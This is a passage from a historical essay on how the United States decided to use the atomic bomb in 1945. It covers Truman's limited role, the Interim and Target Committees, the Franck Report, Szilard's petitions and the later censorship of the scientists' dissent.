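Britain's official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, held that the country was too weak to do more than approve what Washington wanted. Others, such as Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a source of power against the Soviet Union. Hymans objects that both accounts treat Churchill as if he were Britain. Churchill claimed in his memoirs that there was never a moment's discussion of whether to use the bomb, and Hymans replies that Churchill himself prevented it. This claim is well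 supported, because Anderson's proposals and Churchill's refusals survive in writing. It is less clear whether Washington would have listened to a British objection. On 21 June, two weeks before Wilson delivered Britain's consent, Stimson's advisers on the Interim Committee had recommended cancelling the clause that required it.

### What Truman learned in April 1945

Truman learned about the bomb gradually. On his first full day as President, according to his memoirs as cited by the historian Kuznick, Byrnes told him that the United States was building an explosive "great enough to destroy the whole world". Physicists in the project had already considered whether a bomb could do that. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the reaction would die out, because the hot gas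 would radiate energy away faster than fusion released it. The project's scientists accepted this answer among themselves and went ahead with the test.

Stimson and Groves gave Truman his first full briefing on 25 April, in a meeting that Wellerstein estimates lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves brought 23 pages on the physics, the plants, security, foreign research, the budget and the plans for using the weapon. More than a decade later, he recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. In a three-page memorandum, Stimson called the bomb the most terrible weapon in human history, predicted that the American monopoly would not last and warned that modern civilisation might be destroyed.

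In his paper, Groves treated the use of the bomb as settled. He expected the first weapon to be ready about 1 August and named Japan as the target. According to Kuznick, Truman later recalled that Stimson had gravely expressed doubt about whether the United States should ever use the bomb. But Stimson's memorandum was mainly about controlling atomic weapons after the war, and neither paper contained alternatives for Truman to consider. Truman approved Stimson's proposal for an advisory committee.

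### The Target Committee and the Interim Committee

Groves had meanwhile formed a Target Committee of officers and scientists to choose cities, and it first met in late April. The scientists included William Penney, a British physicist who estimated blast damage, and the mathematician John von Neumann. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), the Target Committee looked for important targets in urban areas more than three miles across, which the Air Force was unlikely to bomb before August. Groves wanted the cities undamaged so that he could measure the bomb's effects.

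The committee was asked which city to bomb, but not whether the target should be a city. In May it put Kyoto and Hiroshima at the top of its list. Its members reasoned that because Kyoto was an intellectual centre, its people would be better able to appreciate the weapon's significance. They also wanted the first explosion to be spectacular enough for the world to recognise its importance. They considered the Emperor's palace but rejected it as militarily impractical.

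The Interim Committee was more senior and almost entirely civilian. Stimson chaired it, with Harrison as his deputy. Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton (Arthur's brother) were the scientific members, Ralph Bard was Under Secretary of the Navy, and William Clayton was an Assistant Secretary of State. Byrnes, who held no office at the time, represented Truman. The committee had no members from Congress.

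The Interim Committee's official task, as the museum quotes it, was to study wartime controls, publicity, postwar research and legislation. This leaves out the use of the bomb, although the Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report* describes recommendations on wartime use as part of the committee's charge. Groves later said that the committee existed less for its advice than to assure Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not made the important decisions alone. If he was right, its founders were already thinking about how the decision would look once the public learned of it. Arthur Compton, who sat on the committee's Scientific Panel with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, thought that the bomb's use had seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the beginning.

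On 31 May the committee met from 10:00 to 1:15 and from 2:15 to 4:15, with Marshall and the Scientific Panel. They discussed the stages of the project, its secrecy, what to tell the Soviet Union and what to do about "undesirable scientists". The idea of demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese came up over lunch, when Lawrence suggested it. The others objected that the bomb might fail, that Japan might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would waste the shock of a first attack. These were reasonable objections, but a lunch break was little time in which to test them. (The Scientific Panel looked at the idea again in June, after scientists in Chicago had argued for it in the Franck Report, and again rejected it.)

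Marshall had different doubts, and two days earlier he had told John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, that an ill-considered use of such force might bring condemnation on the United States. Yet the committee agreed on 31 May to seek the greatest psychological effect, and its members thought the best target would be a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Bernstein, whose reading Burr summarises, calls this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing. The wording let officials call the target military even though an attack would kill the families living around the factory.

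Executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide met the committee on 1 June and helped convince it that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in building such plants. The same day, the committee agreed to advise Stimson that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. It reaffirmed this advice on 21 June.

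### Which alternatives reached the President?

On 6 June, Stimson gave Truman the committee's advice, which was to keep the project secret until the first bomb had fallen and to attack early and without warning. He also said he disliked the bombing of whole cities, partly because it would harm America's reputation and partly because it might leave no suitable target for the atomic bomb. The accounts of this meeting do not indicate that he presented a demonstration as an option.

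Groves's biographer Robert Norris, whom the museum cites, lists six options that were under consideration that spring:

- tactical use in support of an invasion;
- a demonstration before observers;
- a demonstration against a military target;
- an attack on a military target;
- an attack on a city with a warning;
- an attack on a city without a warning.

Truman's advisers recommended the last of these to him. There is no good evidence that anyone presented the other five to him for comparison.

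A warning is the most doubtful case. Bard was the only committee member to dissent in writing, and on 27 June he asked for a "preliminary warning" to Japan. Gar Alperovitz, a historian who has long argued that the bombing was unnecessary, cites evidence that Bard discussed this with Truman. But Burr notes that Bard later denied meeting Truman, and the White House appointment logs support the denial.

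Another chance came on 18 June, when Truman met his military advisers to review the plan to land troops on the Japanese island of Kyushu on 1 November. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House* list Admirals Leahy and King, Generals Marshall and Eaker, Stimson, McCloy and Navy Secretary James Forrestal. McCloy recalled after the war that he had suggested letting Japan keep its Emperor as a constitutional monarch and, if that failed, revealing the bomb to force a surrender. In another account he only asked why they should not use the bomb. The official record refers only to "certain other matters", so it does not show which version is right.

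Truman did consider one alternative, softening the demand for unconditional surrender. Joseph Grew, the Acting Secretary of State and a former ambassador to Japan, urged him on 13 June to make clear that Japan could keep its Emperor. The draft of the Potsdam Declaration, the Allied demand for surrender, included such a promise when it reached Truman. Byrnes opposed the passage, and the final version left it out. But Truman's advisers seem to have brought him this as a question about peace terms, and they did not ask him to choose between changing the terms and dropping the bomb.

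### The order of 25 July

Groves drafted the order in Washington, and Stimson and Marshall approved it from Potsdam. General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall at the War Department, sent it to General Carl Spaatz, commander of the strategic air forces in the Pacific. Spaatz was to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed. He was to drop further bombs on those cities as soon as the project had them ready, so the attack on Nagasaki needed no second order.

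Most historians assume Truman saw this document, but Wellerstein said in *Q&A*, an American Institute of Physics interview (Thomas, 2026), that he had found no evidence from the time that Truman did. He suspects Stimson and Marshall would not have thought the President needed or wanted to see it.

Truman did help decide to spare Kyoto. Stimson had insisted since the spring, over Groves's objections, on taking the city off the target list, and he raised it with Truman again on 24 July. According to Stimson's diary, they agreed that destroying Kyoto could embitter the Japanese and push them towards the Soviet Union after the war. Truman understood the conversation differently, writing in his journal the next day that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and to spare women and children.

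Stimson also showed Truman a telegram with the dates on which bombs would be available. Truman was delighted and said that it gave him his cue for issuing the Potsdam Declaration. The telegram covered only plutonium bombs, with one due about 6 August and the next about 24 August. Truman could easily have missed that a uranium bomb would be ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb, and that two attacks might follow within days.

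### Was there a decision?

Truman always said that there was a decision to use the bomb and that he made it. In his memoirs, which the State Department's *Editor's Note* quotes, he wrote that the final decision of where and when to use the bomb "was up to me". In a speech he drafted in December 1945, he described it as the most terrible decision a man ever had to make. Alperovitz and Sherwin agree that he made a real decision, since he chose among several forms of diplomacy and warfare. The Potsdam Declaration supports their view, because Truman chose its timing and accepted its terms with the bomb in mind.

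Bernstein finds instead that Truman never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb. Norris calls Truman's part a decision not to override existing plans. Groves, who had made many of those plans, described Truman's decision as "one of noninterference" (quoted in Wellerstein, *What You May Not Know About Truman*). The historian J. Samuel Walker told a workshop in 2013 that scholars were moving towards a middle position. Wellerstein (2013) summarised it from memory in *The Decision to Use the Bomb*. On this view, officials took it for granted that they would use the bomb, mainly to end the war. They also kept preparing to invade in November, because they could not know whether the bomb would work. The familiar picture of Truman weighing the bomb against an invasion, with casualty figures for each, came later.

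Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, asks what Truman knew. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, summarises the answer as follows. Truman inherited a project in which his input was neither sought nor required, and he mainly let it proceed. Wellerstein thinks that Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima, and that Truman therefore believed he had chosen a military base over a city. On this account, Truman learned that Hiroshima was a city on 8 August, two days after the bombing, and had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki.

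The argument depends heavily on Truman having meant what he wrote in his journal. Bernstein and the historian Richard Frank have allowed that he may have deceived himself about the targets. Byrnes's role is also a difficulty for Wellerstein, because Byrnes had sat on the committee that chose a factory surrounded by homes and was at Potsdam as Truman's Secretary of State. If Truman still thought the target was purely military, Byrnes either did not tell him or failed to make him understand. Wellerstein's rule of not assuming conversations that nobody recorded is a good corrective to historians who filled the gaps with whatever seemed sensible. But he acknowledges that some important conversations went unrecorded, so his account of Truman's ignorance is a strong inference and not a proven fact. The case that Truman left the planning to others is firmer, since it does not depend on what he believed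 about Hiroshima.

On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves informed Marshall that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". Until then, the military had been free to drop each bomb as it became ready unless the President stopped them. That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. He could presumably have given such an order at any time since taking office in April.

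## What did the dissenting scientists ask for, and what became of their appeals?

Most of the scientists who objected to the bombing of Japan wanted the government to try something else first, such as approaching the Soviet Union, demonstrating the bomb, giving a warning or publishing terms of surrender. Few asked the government never to use the bomb.

### Bohr's appeals and the Hyde Park memorandum

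The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark and was advising the project, took his concerns about the postwar world to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. According to an account in the New York Review of Books, he had close friends among Soviet physicists and was certain that, as things stood, the wartime alliance would not survive the peace. He expected an arms race, knew that hydrogen bombs might follow, and thought that nobody could control atomic energy effectively without a very open world. According to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), Bohr urged both governments to consider sharing the technology openly with all nations, including the Soviet Union, to prepare for international control.

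Bohr waited five weeks to see Churchill. When they met on 16 May 1944, Churchill gave him half an hour, half the time promised, and lectured him and his son Aage "like schoolboys", as Aage put it. These details come from *The thinkability of nuclear weapons*, a blog history by johnw. Bohr followed up with a letter praising the project and warning of the international competition to come (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944). In Washington, the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter took a memorandum from Bohr to Roosevelt. Roosevelt saw Bohr on 26 August, and Aage thought the President was taken with Bohr's idea.

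Three weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal at Hyde Park. Their memorandum, reproduced as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* after the British code name for the project, also records their agreement that the bomb might be used against Japan. In the first clause they refused "the suggestion that the world should be informed" with a view to an international agreement. In the third they called for inquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". The official American edition, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, replaces the third clause with a row of dots. Its editors note that American officials had no authenticated text after Roosevelt's death, so Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

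*Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that Roosevelt called Bush to the White House on 22 September and asked whether Bohr was trusted and how Frankfurter had learned of the project. Bush believed that Bohr wanted to disclose the bomb immediately, use it as a threat against Germany, and keep the peace afterwards through British and American control. This leaves out the Soviet Union, whose inclusion was the point of Bohr's proposal. Bush was reporting at second hand and presented his summary as an impression, but if the head of the government's wartime science misunderstood the proposal this badly, Bohr's case had not reached the officials best placed to judge it.

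Bush might have been sympathetic. He feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he did not say so because Lord Cherwell, Churchill's adviser, was in the room. According to Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he and Groves agreed the next day that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet. In another memorandum to Conant, dated 25 September, Bush said he was disturbed that Roosevelt had negotiated postwar policy with Churchill without advice from the Americans who had studied it.

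Roosevelt and Churchill both gave Bohr a hearing, and they had the authority to turn him down. But they did so without consulting their own experts, and to protect a secret that Soviet agents had been penetrating for more than a year. An approach to Stalin in 1944 would therefore have given away less than they supposed. It might still have gained nothing, since Stalin could have taken the offer as proof that the bomb was worth having. When Einstein heard of Bohr's failure, he suggested that they inform leading scientists in other countries themselves, but Bohr thought they should obey the wartime security rules.

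### Rotblat's departure and Szilard's meeting with Byrnes

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Kirstein, 2001) reports that Rotblat was threatened with arrest if he discussed his views, so he said he was leaving to rejoin his family in Europe. His colleagues therefore had no chance to consider his real reason. Few others at Los Alamos asked whether they should go on. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Byers quotes indirectly, said much later that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

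Officials briefly considered what Germany's defeat would mean. On 27 March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves noted that he had heard no such rumours, and that backing out would make a "complete mess", including of the reputations of those who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. Protecting reputations is a poor reason for using a weapon, and Groves's concern for them shows that the money already spent had become an argument for continuing.

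That month Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, arguing that the bomb would matter far more after the war than during it and might leave the United States worse off. He warned that an enemy could smuggle bombs across the long American coastline in peacetime, truck them into cities and detonate them later. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to meet Szilard, but Roosevelt died without opening the letter.

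Szilard then tried to reach Truman through an acquaintance with connections in Kansas City, but got an appointment with Byrnes instead. He went in May with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky of the Metallurgical Laboratory. By Szilard's later account, Byrnes was worried about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary, and thought that American possession of the bomb would make the Russians more manageable. Szilard believed that using it would start an arms race with them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) adds that Byrnes refused to pass the memorandum to Truman.

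### The argument of the Franck Report

The Met Lab's main work was done, so its scientists had more time for such questions. The Army had ordered them to discuss these only in twos and threes, but the younger ones organised seminars anyway. According to Gosling, Arthur Compton's briefing on 2 June about the Interim Committee set off a flurry of activity. Byers thinks Compton did not tell the staff what the committee had advised about using the bomb, but the museum says he did. Nine days after the briefing, a committee of seven, including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, finished a secret report. The chairman of the seven, James Franck, was a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany who had joined the laboratory on condition that he could give his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level of government.

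In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began by explaining why they were writing about politics. They did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national or international policy. But for five years they had been "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind didn't know about, and they felt a duty to urge the government to study it. They made a modest request for attention to a problem that nobody outside the secret could raise, and did not ask for any power to decide.

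The dissenting scientists first considered how the United States might stay safe without an international agreement. They argued that secrecy would not protect it for long, because British scientists already knew the basic facts, French scientists would catch up quickly, and Russian scientists, who had understood the possibilities in 1940, could retrace the American steps within a few years. Trying to corner the supply of uranium might not work either. The largest known deposits were in Western hands, but Czechoslovakia had some, and a country as large as the Soviet Union probably had its own.

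The remaining possibility was to outbuild every other country. Franck and his colleagues accepted that American industry could make more and better bombs, but denied that this would make the country safe. They argued that a rival that feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs planted in American cities beforehand. An arsenal could not prevent such an attack, and retaliation would not undo tens of millions of deaths. Without an agreement, they saw only one protection, which was to disperse the country's industry and the population of its largest cities so that no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking.

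The scientists thought an international agreement was possible because every nation had reason to fear atomic war. They saw lack of trust as the main obstacle, so how the world first learned of the bomb mattered greatly. If the United States dropped it on Japan without warning, they argued, other countries would find it hard to believe that a nation capable of "secretly preparing and suddenly releasing" such a weapon really wanted to abolish it. The damage to the chances of an agreement might outweigh the American lives saved.

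They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations (then the wartime alliance, soon to become an organisation). The United States could then use it on Japan if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a specified area. This would have told voters about the bomb before the government used it on Japan, which none of the officials involved in the decision was proposing.

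Franck and his colleagues also thought that if an agreement looked hopeless, even a demonstration might be a mistake. They expected the country to have a substantial stockpile in five or six years, so they thought it should delay the race and leave others guessing whether the "thing does work". They recognized that without a demonstration the public might not pay for further work, and that if word leaked out, other nations would distrust a weapon developed in secret. They did not know that Soviet intelligence had sources inside Los Alamos, which made a long period of guesswork very unlikely.

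Franck and his colleagues also answered the possible objection that Congress and the public would want a return on the money spent on the bomb. They pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas, and that polls showed the public opposed using it even to end the war sooner. They argued that Americans could understand having a weapon ready only for extreme emergency.

### How the forecasts turned out

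| Forecast in June 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Other nations need three or four years to overcome the American head start | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima |
| They need eight to ten years to draw level | In 1956 the Soviet stockpile was about a tenth of the American one |
| The West cannot keep a monopoly of uranium | The Soviet Union had enough for a bomb by 1949 |
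| Within ten years one bomb may equal 20,000 tons of TNT | The Nagasaki bomb had about that power two months later |
| The first bombs may not break Japan's will to resist | Japan surrendered eight days after Hiroshima, though the Soviet Union had also declared war on it |
| The race will be on "in earnest" the morning after the first use | Stalin gave his program high priority after Hiroshima |
| The American public may not support a first use on civilians | A large majority approved when pollsters asked that August |
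| The race is likely to lead to a nuclear war | No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 |

The Franck Report's forecasts about science and secrecy were good, and its estimate of the Soviet timetable was excellent, much closer than the longer estimates that some officials used to justify relying on an American lead. Franck and his colleagues did worse on politics and strategy. They misjudged American opinion and doubted that the threat of retaliation could keep the peace between armed rivals. That threat has kept the peace so far, though several decades without a nuclear war do not prove that relying on it was ever safe.

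The Franck Report's main claim, that a demonstration would have made international agreement more likely, cannot be tested because nobody tried one. An arms race did follow the bombing, as the report predicted, but David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet program, argues that Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the United States did. If he is right, a demonstration might have spared Hiroshima without preventing the arms race. Sparing the city would still have mattered a great deal, but Franck and his colleagues had based their case mainly on the arms race.

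### The reply of the Scientific Panel, and Bard's dissent

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. In an attached note, Compton criticised the report for overlooking the lives the bomb would probably save. He added that if the bomb went unused in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. Byers objects that the report did address these points. It did mention American lives, but gave no estimate of how many might be lost through a delay.

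The Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, which included Compton himself, replied on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The Panel reported that their fellow scientists were divided. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others wanted to save American lives by using the bomb at once and thought this would also do more to prevent future wars. The Panel was closer to the second group and wrote, "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

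That sentence was true only in the sense that no convincing plan for a demonstration existed. The Panel had four days between Compton's note and its reply, and it could not claim that a serious attempt to design one had failed. Wellerstein (2012) points out in *Martian perspectives* that the project put great effort into making the bombs deadlier and none into working out how a demonstration might end the war without bloodshed.

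The Panel's other recommendation, which has received less attention, was that before using the bomb, the United States should tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that atomic weapons might be ready during the war, and invite suggestions for cooperation. Truman did not do this, apart from his brief remark to Stalin at Potsdam.

The four physicists closed by saying they had no special competence in "the political, social, and military problems" of atomic power. They had just said there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", which is a military and political judgment. Franck's committee had made a similar disclaimer, so the two groups claimed similar authority. But officials had asked for the Panel's opinion, and could later cite it as the scientists' verdict.

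Bard disagreed with the rest of the Interim Committee about warning Japan, and gave his reasons in *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* (1945). He wanted Japan to have two or three days' notice before the bomb was used, mainly because of America's position as "a great humanitarian nation" and its people's sense of fair play. He also suspected that the Japanese government was looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast after the Potsdam conference to explain Russia's position, describe the bomb and offer whatever assurances the President chose to give about the Emperor.

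Bard also suggested direct talks and possible assurances about the Emperor, so Kirstein understates the proposal by calling it a mere two or three days' delay. Bard admitted that nobody could say whether the plan would work: "The only way to find out is to try it out."

### The petitions and the argument over who should speak

In early July Szilard moved from reports to a petition. He had inferred that a test was near when the authorities suddenly forbade telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. He no longer expected to change the government's mind, but he wanted scientists to go on record. In the letter he sent with copies of the petition for other sites, *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), he noted that many people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though protest would have endangered them, while American scientists risked only their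 superiors' displeasure.

Szilard added that the public's ignorance increased the scientists' responsibility, because they were "a sample of the population" and only they could form an opinion. They were hardly a representative sample, and 59 signatures from one laboratory could not stand in for an electorate, but Szilard was right that no better sample was available while the project remained secret.

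Szilard's first draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), dated 3 July, was angrier than the final version. He called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared American air raids on Japan with German raids on England, which Americans had condemned. In the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he replaced these passages with warnings about rival powers and America's "obligation of restraint". Seventy people, including Szilard, signed it.

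Kirstein argues that Compton and many later writers wrongly described Szilard's first draft as a demand never to use the bomb. In both versions, Szilard allowed that the United States might reconsider if Japan refused publicly announced terms. Kirstein is right, but he gives too little weight to the change in the closing request. On 3 July Szilard asked the President to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war", with no exception in that sentence. On 17 July he asked him to rule them out unless Japan had refused terms "made public in detail" and, if it had, to decide in light of his moral responsibilities.

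This made the final petition easier to sign and its conditions easier to meet. Nine days later the Allies published the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept it. Truman could have argued that he had met the first condition, although the declaration lacked detail on the point that mattered most to Japan, the Emperor's future.

Scientists at the Clinton Laboratories in Oak Ridge asked for more. On 13 July, 18 of them endorsed Szilard's draft but replaced its last paragraph with a request that the United States share responsibility with its allies and give "convincing warnings" that a new weapon would follow a refusal to surrender. At least 67 others signed a separate petition asking the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it "without restriction". The microbiologist Gest, one of the signers, later counted the names in the National Archives (*The July 1945 Szilard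 Petition on the Atomic Bomb*). The Potsdam Declaration would not have satisfied either group, since it did not mention a new weapon.

The Army stopped the circulation at Oak Ridge on the ground that a petition implied that a usable bomb existed. Two Clinton scientists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a "counterpetition" in which they accused Szilard of endangering security and claimed to share the feelings of people with sons and daughters fighting in the Pacific. Parker also wrote to Compton that a decisive victory should help to "tame the present hard-booted Russian ego". The Chicago and Oak Ridge petitions that asked for conditions carry 155 signatures in total, and the counterpetition carries two. But most project workers did not know enough about the bomb to sign anything, so these numbers are a poor measure of opinion across the project.

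The petition did not circulate at Los Alamos. Szilard had asked Edward Teller for help, but Teller declined in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945). He doubted that anyone could outlaw a single weapon, and thought that using it in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. He wrote that the "accident" of having built the bomb gave scientists no right to a voice in its use. He believed that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, and that scientists should work to lift the secrecy so that the people could exercise it.

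Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to apply such pressure. Kirstein writes that Oppenheimer thwarted its distribution, but Gest finds that he dissuaded Teller and issued no formal ban. Teller's letter supports Gest. It also suggests that Teller needed little persuading, since he sent Oppenheimer a copy with a note saying he believed they agreed. Oppenheimer's objection is hard to reconcile with his signing of the Panel's advice two weeks earlier, which stated that there was no alternative to military use.

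Teller's view that the people should decide is appealing, but he expected the secrecy to end when the military situation allowed, which in practice meant after the bombing. The people could therefore take responsibility only for bombs after the first two. In his memoirs, Teller concluded that scientists did bear a special responsibility, and that they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to Truman.

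### What 150 scientists voted for

In mid-July 1945, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's director, to poll the staff. According to Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, eight section chiefs showed the questions to members of their groups individually, and each person put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. About two thirds of the eligible academic staff voted. Daniels dated the ballot to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", though 18 July was a Wednesday.

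| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Make a public experimental demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
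| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Adding the first three options gives 87 percent who accepted some military use, at least as a last resort. Adding options 2, 3 and 4 gives 83 percent who wanted some kind of demonstration before full military use or in place of it. Both sums are correct, and they overlap because 72 percent of the voters chose option 2 or 3. *Unexpected Opposition*, an Atomic Archive page, attributes the 87 percent to manipulation of the figures, but the number misleads only if someone uses it to suggest support for what the government was about to do.

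A harder problem is what voters meant by "military demonstration in Japan", the most popular choice. Kirstein notes that people used such phrases for anything from a harmless explosion to an attack on a real target. If the 69 people who chose it meant an attack on a small military target, 61 percent of voters favoured striking Japan straight away in some form, but if they meant an explosion over empty ground, only 15 percent did. Daniels's wording does not settle which they meant, and the ballot left no room to explain.

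Under either reading, few voters chose an immediate attack at full force. Yet on 25 July Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, cited the 15 and 46 percent when he told Groves that the scientists' papers "generally support the present plans for use of the weapon". The 46 percent had asked for a pause after the first bomb to let Japan surrender, but the bombing order that went out the same day did not provide for one.

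JF Ptak Science Books (2008) quotes Compton's answer when Washington asked for his view on 23 July: "My vote is with the majority". He thought the bomb should be used, but no more drastically than needed to bring surrender. No option had won a majority, so Washington could learn little from his answer about what Compton's staff wanted.

### How the papers missed Truman

Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels. On 19 July he gave Compton six unsigned copies and a signed one in a sealed envelope, to be opened only by someone authorised to open the President's mail. Compton passed the papers to Nichols on 24 July, and Nichols sent them to Groves by military courier the next day. Nichols recommended forwarding them to the President "with the proper comments", partly because he thought this would help control the scientists. Groves kept them for a week.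 They reached Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima, and his assistant Harrison put them in a secret file.

In a May 1946 memorandum, which Gest reproduces, the Interim Committee's recording secretary, Gordon Arneson, gave three reasons for withholding the petition: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the President was out of the country. None of these is convincing. A petition asks someone with authority to reconsider, so an earlier decision is no reason to withhold it. The Panel's only member from Chicago was Compton, who disagreed with the petitioners. And although Truman was away, Harrison had sent news of the first test to Potsdam within hours.

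Stimson may not have seen the petition either, although Gest notes that he was back from Europe by 30 July. Harrison told him about the Franck Report on 26 June, but described it as opposing use of the bomb against any enemy country "at this time" and left out the report's conditions for accepting an attack. Compton and Daniels later said that the petitions had gone to the White House, but Arneson's memorandum contradicts this. Kirstein allows that Truman may have seen one critical letter, from the project engineer O. C. Brewster.

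The petitions would probably not have changed the outcome, and Gest never seriously believed that his own would. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and concluded that it would not be enough, though Clifford also wrote that nobody had presented Truman with a full argument for one. But the petitioners had asked Truman, the one elected official who could still stop the attack, to weigh their reasons, and his subordinates answered in his place.

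Officials also watched the signers. On 4 July, the date of Szilard's cover letter, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell seeking evidence against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, 1945). Officials later compiled lists that sorted the Chicago signers into "important" and "not important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the officials wanted the lists for retaliation, while Kirstein finds no evidence of a purge. According to the museum, few signers continued in weapons work after the war, because they could not get clearance or did not want to.

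### What the censors removed

After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition, but Groves had it classified secret again. An officer explained to him that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed secret for more than a decade. A copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* is stamped as declassified in July 1957, while Gest dates the release to September 1958.

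The Franck Report came out sooner, with cuts. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of it, asked for permission to publish, and the following month the Manhattan Project gave him eight changes to make. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) traces these changes, a few of which had some connection with security. The censors removed references to thorium, which Groves was secretly trying to buy up around the world. Where the report called the bomb "a million times more destructive" than a rocket bomb, they changed "million" to "thousand", perhaps to avoid hinting at a hydrogen bomb.

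Other changes protected no technical secret. The censors cut statements that the way the world first learned of the bomb would be of "great, perhaps fateful importance" and that a surprise attack might destroy the chances of an agreement. They also cut the closing appeal to treat the bomb's use as a matter of long-range national policy. Franck and his colleagues had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and the censors replaced this with a phrase about considerations of military tactics. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the altered text in May 1946, while Congress was still debating who should control atomic energy.

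Franck and his colleagues feared that an early, unannounced attack might lead other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany". The sentence expressing this fear was covered so thoroughly with ink and typed crosses that no published version contained it. Wellerstein deciphered it from an original copy in 2014, with some doubt about one word.

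## Did Congress and the public gain control after Hiroshima?

Within a year of Hiroshima, Congress had taken atomic energy away from the Army and given itself a legal right to know how the government was using it. The public gained much less. Voters now knew that atomic weapons existed, but officials still chose what else to tell them, and Congress made much of the wartime secrecy permanent by law.

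### What the government published in August 1945

Most Americans first heard of the bomb from the White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945), issued sixteen hours after the attack on Hiroshima. Truman said that all the work on atomic energy would normally be public, but that for the present he would withhold the production processes and some military applications while officials looked for ways to protect the world from sudden destruction. He also promised to ask Congress for a commission to control atomic power in the United States.

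A much longer account followed on 12 August, a technical and administrative history of the project that the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth had been writing since 1944. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reproduces notes of a 2 August meeting where Stimson, Groves, Conant and British representatives argued over whether to release it. The British resisted, and the Quebec Agreement required their consent. Truman did not approve the release until after the bombing of Nagasaki.

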